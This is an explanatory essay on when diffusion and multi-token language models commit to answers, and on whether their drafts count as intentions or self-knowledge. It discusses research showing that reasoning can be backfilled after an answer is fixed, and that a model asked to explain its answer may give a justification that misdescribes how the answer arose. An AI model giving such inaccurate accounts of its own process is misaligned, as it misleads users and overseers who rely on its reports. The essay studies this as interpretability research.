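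The share of problems that were answer-first rose from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2% at the hardest. Longer working may explain some of this rise, since it pushes the median reasoning token later even if the answer commits no later.

### Longer canvases and a different model

The MATH-500 result depends on the size of the canvas and on the model. Yeom and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further training on human preferences, and with Dream-7B. The table shows typical backfill without the restriction, and the number of points by which the restriction raised accuracy:

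| Canvas | LLaDA-8B backfill | Gain | LLaDA-1.5 backfill | Gain | Dream-7B backfill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

On a short canvas, the two LLaDA models fix an answer early and then fill most of the remaining space with reasoning that leads up to it. With 1,024 positions, the typical response has hardly any of this backfill, but responses vary widely. Even on the longest canvas, backfill made up at least a tenth of the reasoning in over 40% of LLaDA-8B's responses.

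Dream almost always writes its working before its answer. This may be because it started out as an autoregressive model, which writes from left to right, but its data and later training also differ from LLaDA's. Its accuracy gains don't track its backfill, which stayed close to zero. At 1,024 positions, 54 of its unrestricted responses filled the whole canvas, and all of them were wrong. Excluding them reduces the gain to one point, which could be chance.

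On two programming tests, the restriction made no measurable difference. A program has no short answer that could become permanent separately from its working.

### Delaying only the answer

The restriction changes the order of the whole response, so it can't show that the timing of the answer itself matters. Yeom and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that holds back a single token.

1. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The wrong options were answers to other questions, of roughly the same size as the right one.
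2. The canvas started with 280 masks for the reasoning and one for the letter of the answer, with fixed labels in front of each part.
3. In a free run, the model filled in the canvas as usual, and the researchers noted when each token committed.
4. In a second run, the system could not keep the letter until step 140, about halfway through.
5. In a third run, the system held back a reasoning token until step 140 instead. This was a token that had committed at almost the same moment as the letter in the free run.

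The third run shows whether holding back any early token would help. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over the matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 13.9 |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, but delaying a reasoning token had almost no effect. Dream gained the most, partly because it had more errors to fix. Compared with the free run, the delay removed about a quarter of the errors in each LLaDA model and about a third in Dream. Yeom and colleagues can't explain why Dream did so badly without the delay.

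In the free runs, LLaDA-8B typically committed the letter at around the sixth of 281 steps, when nearly all of the reasoning was still missing. It was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of these questions may have been easy to answer by elimination, because the wrong options were unrelated to the problem. Even so, the network must have done a good deal of the work in those few passes. Delaying the letter until half of the reasoning was written changed LLaDA-8B's choice on only 7.2% of the questions. The delay corrected a wrong answer on 4.5% of the questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 1.2%.

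A log of commitments records only when each token became permanent, so it can't show the order of the hidden computation. By the time an answer is committed on the sixth pass, the network has completed six full runs, and it may have computed something like "half of two is one" internally before any of those words appeared.

The experiment also changes the behaviour it measures, because reserving a slot for the answer encourages very early commitment. On MATH-500, where the models had no such slot, LLaDA-8B committed to its answer 23% of the way through and Dream 42%, compared with 2% and 0.7% in this experiment. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over to ordinary responses. The answer letter might also matter because it is an unusually influential token, regardless of its role as the answer. The comparison token doesn't rule this out, since it matched the letter in timing but not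 in influence.

### Why starting from the end can help

Writing the end first can make a task much easier, as it does on star graphs, where a model has to pick the one arm that leads to a given goal. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion and next-token models on this task, using the same basic network for both.

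Suppose one arm runs 3→6→0→9→4, the other runs 3→7→2→5→8, and the goal is 4. A left-to-right model has to trace the whole arm before it can write the 6. A diffusion model can put 4 in the last position and look for the edge that leads to it, which comes from 9. The edge leading to 9 comes from 0, and the edge leading to 0 comes from 6. Each step is a lookup, because only one edge leads into each node after the start.

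The trained diffusion models filled in the path in this backward order, and they needed far fewer training examples than the next-token models, especially on larger graphs. Next-token models could also learn the task if they were also trained to predict the graph's description, though on some of the larger graphs 50 million examples were still not enough.

The diffusion models' advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the task. When the models had to give the path in reverse, next-token models learned as quickly as diffusion models. When they had to give only the node after the start, a diffusion model could not write the later nodes first, and it needed as many examples as a next-token model. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found an efficient shortcut and had not learned to look ahead.

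The shortcut is flexible. In a graph with false turnings at both ends and a known node in the middle, the diffusion model started from the middle and worked outwards. But the shortcut works only with enough passes. On a path of 20 nodes, the model got nearly all the nodes right when it filled in one or two per pass, 76% when it filled in four, and 36% when it filled in eight. The end of the path must also be on the canvas. When the researchers divided a ten-node path into two blocks, the model filled in the first block forwards and worked backwards only in the second. DiffusionGemma could therefore use the shortcut only within a single canvas.

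Trainin and colleagues also tested full-size models on three planning tasks. Dream and DiffusionGemma did better than the autoregressive models on Countdown and Sudoku. DiffusionGemma did much worse on planning trips between cities, apparently in large part because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers. In Google's test, DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles before special training, but Trainin and colleagues used small grids, with answers of about 24 tokens, and included solved examples in the prompt. The diffusion and autoregressive models also differ in size and training, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the star graph results.

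The goal of a star graph problem is given in the question, so a model can copy it onto the canvas first without risk. But LLaDA has to calculate the answer to a mathematics problem, and committing to an answer early removes the chance to correct it.

### Overwriting a keyword

A model could also settle an outcome while leaving the wording open. For example, it might already be certain to mention a required word while the word's position in the text is still unclear. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) studied this in LLaDA with prompts that asked for particular keywords, a certain length or a positive tone.

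They used a technique called guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference so that the text follows the prompt more closely. From a partly filled canvas, they generated 24 continuations with guidance and 24 without. They considered the outcome settled if at least 90% of the unguided continuations met the requirement and guidance added no more than ten percentage points, and if both conditions still held at every later point they tested.

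Many prompts never reached a point where switching guidance off stopped affecting success, and others met the requirement without guidance from the start. Among the rest, success was typically settled while most of the canvas was still masked (70% for keywords, 78% for length and 55% for tone). Switching guidance off continued to affect which tokens the model wrote until between 50% and 85% of the way through, long after it had stopped affecting success.

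The researchers then tried to undo a settled outcome. They took 100 responses in which LLaDA had already committed a required keyword and, halfway through generation, replaced it with a different word that the model could not change. When generation continued, the keyword reappeared elsewhere in 96% of the texts with guidance and 92% without it, typically about five words from its old position.

Some of the texts would have contained the keyword twice anyway. In the 68 that would have contained it only once, the keyword reappeared in 94% with guidance and 88% without. As a control, the researchers overwrote other words in the same way, and the keyword stayed in the text every time.

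So the model had not settled on one particular token in one particular place. This doesn't mean that it kept a goal from one pass to the next. LLaDA has no memory of earlier passes, and the prompt still asked for the keyword, so a network reading the prompt for the first time would have had the same instruction to add the missing word. Zhou and colleagues also ran dozens of continuations to find out whether an outcome was settled, rather than reading it from a state inside the network. Their result describes where the process would almost always end up, which is compatible with the model having no representation of that outcome.

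Overwriting one word can't test a requirement about length or tone, because no single token determines whether the text meets it. For these requirements, only the continuations provide evidence that the outcome settles before the wording does.

### Reasons written after the answer

The finished text of a diffusion model doesn't show the order in which its tokens became permanent. In the robe problem, the calculation appears before "The answer is 3", but if the 3 became permanent first, the network wrote the calculation with the answer already in place. The calculation may still be correct, and may even match what the network computed internally, but its position before the answer is not evidence that it helped produce the answer.

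An autoregressive model can't condition its reasoning on an answer token that comes later in the text. But its hidden states can still contain information about the answer before it writes the reasoning. Dong and colleagues' probes, for example, predicted a model's final answer from its states at the prompt. For both kinds of model, the order of the finished text doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the answer. With a diffusion model, logging each pass at least reveals part of the order in which it actually produced the text.

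The order of text on the page can also mislead when the answer comes first. Yu and colleagues (2026), cited by Yeom and colleagues, asked diffusion models to print the answer before the reasoning and found that difficult answers could still stabilize after the reasoning. DiffusionGemma did something similar on the arithmetic problem where it corrected an answer at the start of the canvas. The final answer seems to have depended on the working below it, which a reader might dismiss as an afterthought.

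Suppose a user then asks LLaDA, "Why did you say 3?" The model receives the finished conversation as input, with the calculation printed before the answer. The obvious reply is that half of two is one, and two plus one is three. That reply justifies the answer, but it could be wrong about how the model arrived at it, and nothing in the conversation would reveal the mistake. The sampling program could have recorded which token the model generated first, but the model doesn't see that record when it replies.

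## Is a prediction of one's own words an intention to say them?

"I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from this contrast, which the grammar of the two sentences doesn't reveal. The contrast bears on the condition that a model's representation of its upcoming words must help bring them about, and that if the two don't match, the words must count as the mistake. MTP heads and diffusion models both represent later words before the text is final, but those representations might be predictions, as in Anscombe's example of being sick.

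### Evidence and reasons

The same sentence can express either a prediction or an intention. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, discusses Anscombe's example "I am going to fail this exam". If someone asks why, a student who is making a prediction might give evidence, such as "I've failed every other one in this class." A student who intends to fail might say, "I want to annoy my parents," which explains what makes failing attractive. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a test: a statement about what the speaker will do expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that calls for a reason for acting.

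The test is hard to use on a language model. If a chatbot writes "I'm going to recommend the train" and a user asks why, it will give reasons, because people normally do so at that point in a conversation. Those reasons may have played no part in producing the recommendation. Nobody can put the question to a draft inside the system. Anscombe's other way of drawing the contrast is more useful here because it depends on what happens when something goes wrong.

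### The shopper and the detective

A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but mistakes in them are corrected differently. If the shopper's list says butter and he has bought margarine, he has bought the wrong thing, and it would be absurd to correct that by changing his list. If the detective's list says butter, the detective should change it to margarine. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because what the man buys is supposed to match his own list, while the detective's list is supposed to match what the man buys.

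Anscombe adds that the shopper's list has the same relation to the basket whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him. A plan could therefore guide a model's words even if its content came from a user's request. She also limits the point to cases where the mismatch between list and basket is the only mistake. A shopper who learns that a guest can't eat butter has a good reason to change the list. Similarly, a draft that changes may still be a plan rather than a record, unless it changes only because the output turned out differently.

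### When the main model overrules the draft

Suppose an MTP head drafts "sofa" and the main model's check rejects it. The system replaces "sofa" with another word and continues from there, and nothing pushes the later text back towards "sofa". Developers also train drafters to match existing text or the main model, and when Google fine-tunes a main model, it retrains the drafter to match the new version. Nobody retrains a main model because it failed to write what the drafter predicted. Both the draft and the drafter are corrected in the same way as the detective's record.

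Lossless checking strengthens the argument, because the output then follows the main model's probabilities whatever the drafter predicts. In the earlier example, the main model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.2 and "rug" 0.3. If the drafter is completely certain of "rug", the system proposes it every time and accepts it with probability 0.3. Otherwise it draws a replacement, which is "mat" five times in seven and "sofa" twice in seven. The drafter's certainty therefore doesn't make "rug" more likely, and the text continues with "mat" 50% of the time, "sofa" 20% and "rug" 30%, as it would without a drafter.

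The draft can still affect a single run. With the original drafter, the system always accepted both "mat" and "rug", so the text contained whichever word the drafter randomly drew. A researcher who swapped one drafted token for the other would change the text, so the draft seems to pass the test of altering a representation to see whether the words change.

But the draft has this effect only because the system chooses at random among the words the main model allows, and the drafter's draw supplies part of that randomness. Averaged over many runs, a word appears no more often when the drafter favours it. If the system always writes the main model's most probable token, the draft has no effect on the wording, because the system accepts a drafted token only if the main model would have picked the same one.

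### When the draft shapes the text

A defender of drafts could point to systems with looser checks, where the draft helps cause the output. If the drafter gives a word such as "sofa" too high a probability, that word can appear more often in the text.

It is harder to find a mismatch between draft and output that would count against the output. If a loose check rejects a drafted word, the system still discards it, and if the check accepts the word, the draft and the text automatically agree. Suppose separate heads draft "She flew to New Angeles" and the loose check accepts it. The sentence is wrong, but it matches the draft, which already contained the mistake.

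Another reply is that the extra head improved the trunk during training on star graphs, and the trunk's states do steer the text. Those states are a better candidate for an intention than the draft, but they are a different representation. The extra head helps explain why the trunk has them, but it doesn't guide the writing itself.

The trunk's states need not also be forecasts just because this kind of training, like ordinary next-token training, makes the network fit a fixed text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the closely related inference that a model can only predict tokens because that is what its first stage of training rewarded. When a model generates text, there is no existing text for its main head to match, and its predictions determine what the text will be. Similarly, if the detective became so good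 at anticipating the shopper's purchases that the shopper stayed at home and sent the detective's list to the shop, the shop would have to fill the list as an order, even though the detective had made it as a forecast.

To test whether a trunk state works as a plan or a forecast, a researcher could force an awkward word into the middle of a rhyming line. If the state for "rabbit" works as a plan, the model should still steer the rest of the line toward "rabbit". If it works as a forecast, the state should change to represent whichever ending has become most likely. A single change of ending would be weak evidence of a forecast, because a poet might sensibly change a plan too. The researcher would need to vary how hard "rabbit" was to reach and measure how much difficulty it took before the model switched to another ending.

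*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses the word "intention" much more broadly, for a model's whole internal state before it emits any token. It describes generation as the collapse of this state into one text, and proposes measures of the state's uncertainty, complexity and recoverable information. But a state may contain a lot of information because it leaves many continuations open, whereas an intention normally selects one. The paper doesn't claim that models literally think like humans, and calling the state an intention doesn't show whether it is a plan or a forecast.

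### Tokens on a canvas

In a diffusion model, the draft itself becomes the output. When LLaDA commits "Angeles" in the sentence about Ana, it rules out "New" and leaves a choice between "Los" and "Port". This resembles the role the philosopher Michael Bratman gives to intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that intentions control what people do, resist reconsideration and serve as starting points for further planning. Someone who has decided to meet a friend for lunch stops considering trips out of town and starts looking for a restaurant.

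But a committed token can't be an intention to write that same word, because an intention can fail and this word is already in the text, even if the user can't see it yet. The committed "Angeles" does constrain the other words, but the finished part of a wall also constrains where the next bricks go, so constraining what comes later isn't enough to make something an intention.

An uncommitted token can still differ from the final text. LLaDA's first-pass predictions of "New" and "Angeles" look like guesses. People usually keep a plan until they have a reason to drop it, and they don't normally plan to do two things they know to be incompatible. LLaDA's discarded predictions didn't persist, and they didn't fit together.

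The keyword experiment gives more support to the idea of a plan, since LLaDA usually restored an overwritten word somewhere else. But the instruction in the prompt set the standard that the output had to meet, and the experiment doesn't show that the uncommitted tokens on the canvas represented that instruction.

DiffusionGemma comes closer to the shopper's direction of fit. If the canvas contains a random "cheese" where the network confidently predicts "Los", the system changes the canvas to match the prediction. The network learned to do this by recovering real texts from damaged copies. It is like someone restoring an old shop sign, who repaints it to match a belief about its original wording. But the restorer's belief has to match the original sign. When DiffusionGemma writes a new answer, there is no original, so its prediction can be right only about the text it is helping to produce.

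The predictions also adapt to the canvas, as when DiffusionGemma corrected its answer to an arithmetic problem. The model could have been responding to evidence, as a forecaster does, or to a reason, as a planner does, and we can't tell which from the change alone.

A third possibility is that an uncommitted token is part of an unfinished act. Some philosophers influenced by Anscombe deny that an intention is a separate mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Thompson thinks that to intend to do something is already to be in progress towards doing it, even if one has hardly begun. A woman can be writing a letter when there is only "Dear" on the page. This view fits diffusion quite well, because each pass works on the passage that will become the answer. A description of the act can also be true before the words are settled. After the first pass in the example, LLaDA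 was naming a destination but was not yet writing "Los Angeles".

But a fire can be spreading, or a puddle freezing, without any intention. Thompson's account is about intentional actions in progress, so we can't use it to decide whether a model's writing is intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another difficulty, about someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. They can no longer do what they intended, and it is hard to explain how their walk is still aimed at the shortest route without mentioning an intention separate from the walking. When LLaDA commits to a wrong answer early, it too can no longer give the right one, and nothing on the canvas shows that its writing was ever aimed at the right answer.

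### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher J. David Velleman holds that intentions are themselves predictions. If he is right, the contrast between intention and prediction is much less sharp. According to his definition, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* quotes, an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that a person forms because they want it to come true, and the person's expectation includes the idea that it works in this way. On this view, a woman who decides to take a walk expects to take one, wants that expectation to come true, and goes out partly because of it.

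It may be rational for a person to believe that she will go out before she has any evidence that she will. In *Free Will XV*, Holton describes Velleman's idea that someone can be in a position where either of two incompatible beliefs would be correct if she adopted it. If she concludes that she will take a walk, she will take one, and if she concludes that she will stay in, she will stay in. This isn't true of her beliefs about the weather, because believing that it will rain doesn't make it rain.

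A main head's predictions are self-fulfilling in a similar way. If a researcher raises its probability for "mat" from 0.5 to 0.9, and the system samples from those probabilities, the model will write "mat" 90% of the time. The new prediction is as accurate as the old one. But if the researcher raises a drafter's probability for "rug" to 1 under lossless checking, the model still writes "rug" 30% of the time, so the drafter is wrong more often. Looser acceptance rules make a draft partly self-fulfilling. DiffusionGemma's predictions can be self-fulfilling too, because the system uses them to fill the canvas and passes them back to the network.

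A self-fulfilling prediction is not always an intention. An insomniac may be so worried that he won't fall asleep that the worry keeps him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. This is why Velleman also requires a desire for the prediction to come true. A language model stuck in a loop can be in a similar position to the insomniac. After writing "the the", it may predict another "the", and writing that one makes the next even more likely. To show that a draft is an intention in Velleman's sense, researchers would also have to find something in the network that works like this desire, and evidence that the network represents the prediction as self-fulfilling.

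Philosophers dispute the view even for people. Bratman argues that someone can intend to do something without believing they will do it. They may intend to move a fallen tree while doubting they are strong enough, or intend to stop at a bookshop while knowing they often forget and go straight home. But the philosopher Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". If intending involves believing that one will act, that would explain the oddity.

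Anscombe observes that "I am not going to" can express an intention while "I am going to" expresses a belief, and that the two might occur together. A smoker who has resolved to quit might also predict that she will give in. If her resolution were a belief that she won't smoke, she would be contradicting herself. It seems more natural to say that she has resolved to quit but expects to fail. Velleman's view also complicates the shopping example. If the shopper's intention to buy butter was a belief that he would buy it, that belief was false when he came home with margarine. A defender could accept that both the belief and the purchase were mistakes, but would then have to explain why people correct the purchase rather than the list.

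Causal accounts face a further problem, because an intention can cause the action it represents without making that action intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes them so nervous that they start shaking, but they aren't shaking intentionally. Similarly, suppose a researcher amplified a network's representation of "rabbit" so strongly that it wrote "rabbit" over and over. The representation would cause the word, but not by guiding a line of verse towards it. So an experiment has to show how a state affects the text as well as whether it does.

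### Williams on intention-like states

In a preprint, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares models' internal states with human intentions, using five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He doesn't mean them as an agreed definition. He discusses the preprint in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

| Property | Example in people | How language models compare, according to Williams |
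|---|---|---|
| Directive function: the state serves to change the world | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing that there is some | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality: it can concern the near or distant future | Clicking one's fingers now, or retiring in several decades | Fairly strong evidence, but how far ahead is unclear |
| Abstraction: it can be detailed or vague | Performing an exact dance step, or getting a well-paid job | Fairly strong evidence, but how abstract is unclear |
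| Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Deciding to eat the cake despite wanting to lose weight | The weakest resemblance |
| Planning: it leads to further intentions and rules out others | Buying tickets for a holiday and turning down a clashing invitation | Fairly strong evidence, mostly from poetry |

Williams applies these properties to two kinds of state. The first is a function vector, which represents a task. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model can predict that the next word is "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found an internal state that helps produce such opposites. When they inserted this state into the model as it processed the word "common" alone, the model output "rare".

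The second kind is an output feature, a state that pushes the model towards a particular output. Williams's example comes from Anthropic's research on rhyming, in which Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The early feature for "rabbit" influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. The researchers also found signs that a more general feature, for rhyming with "it", activated features for specific rhymes. Williams compares this to a person who has a goal and then chooses a way to achieve it.

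The complications about directive function partly concern a model's history. Some philosophers think a state has a function in a richer sense only if it exists because of what it does, just as people have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. In pure next-token training, the model never generates text, so states that later steer its writing may exist only because they were useful for prediction. Williams thinks other kinds of training could select states for their effects on generated text, so some models might have directive states in the richer sense while others don't. By this reasoning, the case for directive function in this sense is stronger for DiffusionGemma's predictions than for those of a drafter trained only to match its main model, because Google rewarded DiffusionGemma for the answers it produced.

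A function vector that is active while a model processes a prompt may only describe the task, because the model isn't writing anything yet. The same state could start to direct what the model writes once the answer begins.

Commitment is the biggest problem. At the end of the first line of the poem, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and all of them influence what follows. Williams imagines running the model ten times and getting "rabbit" seven times. The features make some endings more likely, but none of them determines which one the model writes. He allows that researchers might still find a feature that does, but suspects that the difficulty comes from how these networks work. An MTP draft can look more committed because it has one definite token in each position, but a lossless check discards the first rejected token and everything after it.

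Williams doesn't think the question has a simple yes-or-no answer, and suggests it may be more informative to say in which respects a state resembles an intention. His PhilPeople profile, *Iwan Williams*, also lists a somewhat more favourable paper. In it, he and five colleagues argue that three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may all arise in at least some generative models.

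### Does the sampler choose?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the random draw that picks each token is not a choice, since "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". To choose, an agent has to respond to reasons and take the action as its own. Keshet thinks that models which generate several answers and keep the most frequent one don't choose either, because they select an answer by counting, without endorsing it.

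Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a decision, but randomness can't be the main obstacle to calling a prediction an intention. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, yet it doesn't make the model seem any more like an author. People can also act intentionally while leaving some details to chance. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two cafés still intends to have coffee. A model writing a story could, in principle, intend to seat the cat somewhere and let the sampler settle whether it's on the mat or the sofa. But if a user asks where Ana went, a model that intends to tell the truth can't leave New York or Los Angeles to chance. Sampling therefore counts more heavily against an intention to use particular words than against an intention to convey a gist, so long as the gist doesn't depend on the draw.

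Most of Keshet's case rests on a different claim, that a model's states have meaning only for the people who interpret them, like the reading on a thermometer. Functionalists object that mental states are defined by their causal roles, so a machine with the right organization would have them. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that the states mean anything to the machine. But many functionalists also care about a system's internal organization, which experiments on output features investigate. Keshet also states that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it has generated.

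His conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than a representation that guides output and sets a standard for it. A model could have such a representation without being the kind of thing that deserves blame.

### Plans for whole tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), look for intentions on a larger scale than single words. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, which carry information about the world and affect what the models write. They leave open whether their dispositions to act are also stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs, desires and intentions.

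Their best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, language models that can use tools such as editors and test programs. An agent can divide a large job into parts, write the code, run tests and try again when a test fails. It often writes a bullet-point plan first and then follows it. According to interpretationism, an influential view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, and an agent's behaviour seems easy to explain this way.

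Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goal, and the agents they describe start each session with no memory of the last. They think instability may be the most serious threat, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest in reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that the varying behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

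The fact that users set the goals matters to whether the desires are the agent's own. It matters less to direction of fit, since Anscombe's shopper can follow a list that somebody else wrote. The agent's response to a mistake is more informative. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to identify beliefs and intentions from internal states are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. If a plan calls for a working login page and the test fails, a coding agent normally repairs the code rather than crossing the login page off the plan.

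So an agent's written plan is more like a shopping list than an MTP draft is. The plan guides the work, and if the agent fails to carry it out, the mistake is in the work. But the plan is also in the transcript, so the agent can follow it by reading it back, as the forgetful Moria does with her diary.

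## Is a model that rereads its own draft observing itself?

Moria, the woman who looks up her plans in her diary, learns what she is going to do the way a spectator would. A diffusion language model seems to be in her position on every pass. Each pass writes words on a canvas and discards its internal states, and the next pass starts by reading the canvas. If that is how the model finds out what it is writing, an explicit draft makes its self-knowledge worse, because the third condition rules out access gained by reading one's own output.

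### The case against drafts

A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA loses its internal states after every pass, including those for positions that are still masked. On the next pass, it has to work things out again from the partly filled text, and it may reach a different result. Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, call this loss the "hard reset". Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaState*, call it the "Information Island" issue and argue that it harms reasoning. They call the change in results between passes "drift".

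The case against drafts has four steps:

1. Between passes, a basic masked diffusion model keeps only the tokens on its canvas.
2. So whatever it has at the start of a pass about its own plan comes from reading those tokens.
3. Knowledge that comes from reading one's own words is observational.
4. An autoregressive model keeps its internal states as well as its words, so it has another source.

If this is right, the model with the more explicit draft has the more observational self-knowledge.

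### What the cache adds

The autoregressive model's memory, called the key-value cache, is less of an advantage than it sounds. For every token so far, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key affects how strongly later positions attend to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. In an example from the online explainer *kv cache*, a model has processed "Time flies" and the system picks "fast" as the next word. The cache lets the system run only "fast" through the network instead of all three words.

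Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked whether the cache contains anything the network couldn't recompute. They generated 30 tokens with and without the cache in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and every token matched. The keys and values are fixed functions of the state at each position, which the network can compute again from the same text, so caching them saves time without adding information.

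Whether the network could recover knowledge from the text is too broad a test for whether that knowledge is observational. By that test, an autoregressive model's cached states are no better than LLaDA's canvas. Suppose a friend asks a woman where she would like to eat, and she decides on the Thai restaurant. If she forgot the conversation and he asked again in the same circumstances, she might well make the same decision. Her decision can be recovered from his question together with facts about her, but she didn't learn it from the question. When a network recomputes its states, its weights play the part of her tastes and habits. An onlooker with only the transcript lacks those weights, and one who ran them on the transcript would be running the same model.

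*Is Practical Knowledge in Any Sense Based on Observation?* (Castellà, 2023) draws a related distinction for people. A woman is driving to a convention on what she believes is the only road there. If she forgot that she was on that road, she would stop believing that she was on her way. Castellà accepts that her knowledge therefore requires information that other people could get by looking, but denies that observation is one of its grounds. Similarly, a network's states depend on the text, but the text needn't be its evidence for what it is about to write.

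Recomputation raises another difficulty, because the model computes the same states from a text whoever wrote it. Developers can write the start of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. A model that couldn't tell those words from its own would seem to be merely reading both.

G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. They took answers to the same 20 prompts from five models and measured how uncertain each model's next-token predictions were as it processed each answer. Every model was more certain when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's. The difference in entropy was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in models of about 70 billion. For scale, a prediction split 98% to 2% has an entropy of about 0.1. The version of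 Llama 70B without post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, didn't show the effect.

G. and Lindsey trace part of this to an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, given what the network had predicted. Changing that representation changed how uncertain the next predictions were. Surprise depends on the network as well as the text, since the same sentence can be surprising to one network and not to another. But an old answer would be just as unsurprising to a fresh copy of the model, so the effect identifies words the model would be likely to write, whether or not it wrote them.

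Researchers can also separate the stored states from the text by altering the states and leaving the text unchanged. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing this changed whether a model accepted a prefilled word as its own. The model could not have based that change on the transcript, which stayed the same.

### What a diffusion model actually rereads

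The second step of the argument, that a diffusion model gets its plan from the canvas, doesn't distinguish words the model has written from words it is about to write. In the example about Ana, the third pass reads "Angeles", which is already part of the output, but not the model's earlier prediction for the masked word before "Angeles". LLaDA never rereads its predictions for the gaps, so it has to compute what comes next from what it has written, as an autoregressive model does.

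On the first pass, the canvas contains none of the model's own words, so any information the model has about its answer comes from the prompt and its weights.

DiffusionGemma better fits the description of a model rereading its draft. Every position on its canvas holds a token that may still change, and the next pass also receives a blend of the candidates for each position.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA's final-layer state at each position with its state at the same position one pass later, using ten school mathematics problems. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was between about 0.96 and 0.99. The network therefore nearly rebuilds the states it has just lost, partly because the system kept only about two new tokens per pass,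 so the canvas hardly changed.

Zhong and colleagues also applied the model's prediction head to its intermediate layers. At positions that were still masked, later layers were better at predicting the word the model eventually wrote. So the states at those positions carry information about words the model has not yet written.

This makes LLaDA less like Moria, who would have no plan if she lost her diary. LLaDA uses the prompt and the words so far to recompute most of what it loses between passes, much as an autoregressive model would recompute its states if someone deleted its cache.

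But a masked diffusion model is less able than an autoregressive one to find out later how it came to write something, though it may be no worse at knowing what it is about to write. If a researcher cuts off an autoregressive transcript after any word, the network can recompute the states from which it predicted the next one. A masked diffusion model's finished text doesn't show the order in which it wrote the words, so to recompute LLaDA's states just before it wrote "Los", the researcher would also need to know that "Angeles" was already there and "yesterday" was not.

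### Passing on more than words

If the next pass could rebuild everything that mattered, passing the old states on would make no difference. Rozonover and colleagues tested this with a method called Relay, which feeds the final-layer states from one pass into the next:

h_{k+1} = f(E(x_k) + R(h_k))

Here x_k is the canvas at pass k, E turns its tokens into embeddings, h_k is the set of states carried over from the previous pass, R is a small module that adapts them, and f is the main body of the network. An ordinary masked diffusion model has no R(h_k) term. The researchers trained small networks, with about seven million parameters, on difficult Sudoku puzzles:

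| Training | Puzzles solved | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masked diffusion | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Practice at filling cells in an order the network chooses | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| The same practice, with states carried over | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| The same, and trained to make the carried states useful to the next pass | 62.7% | 7.4 |

The increase from 38.7% to 58.4% is strong evidence that the tokens alone did not preserve everything useful. For code, the main benefit was speed. With Relay, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 42.1% of the HumanEval problems in an average of 88 passes, compared with 42.7% in 118 passes after the same kind of training without carried states.

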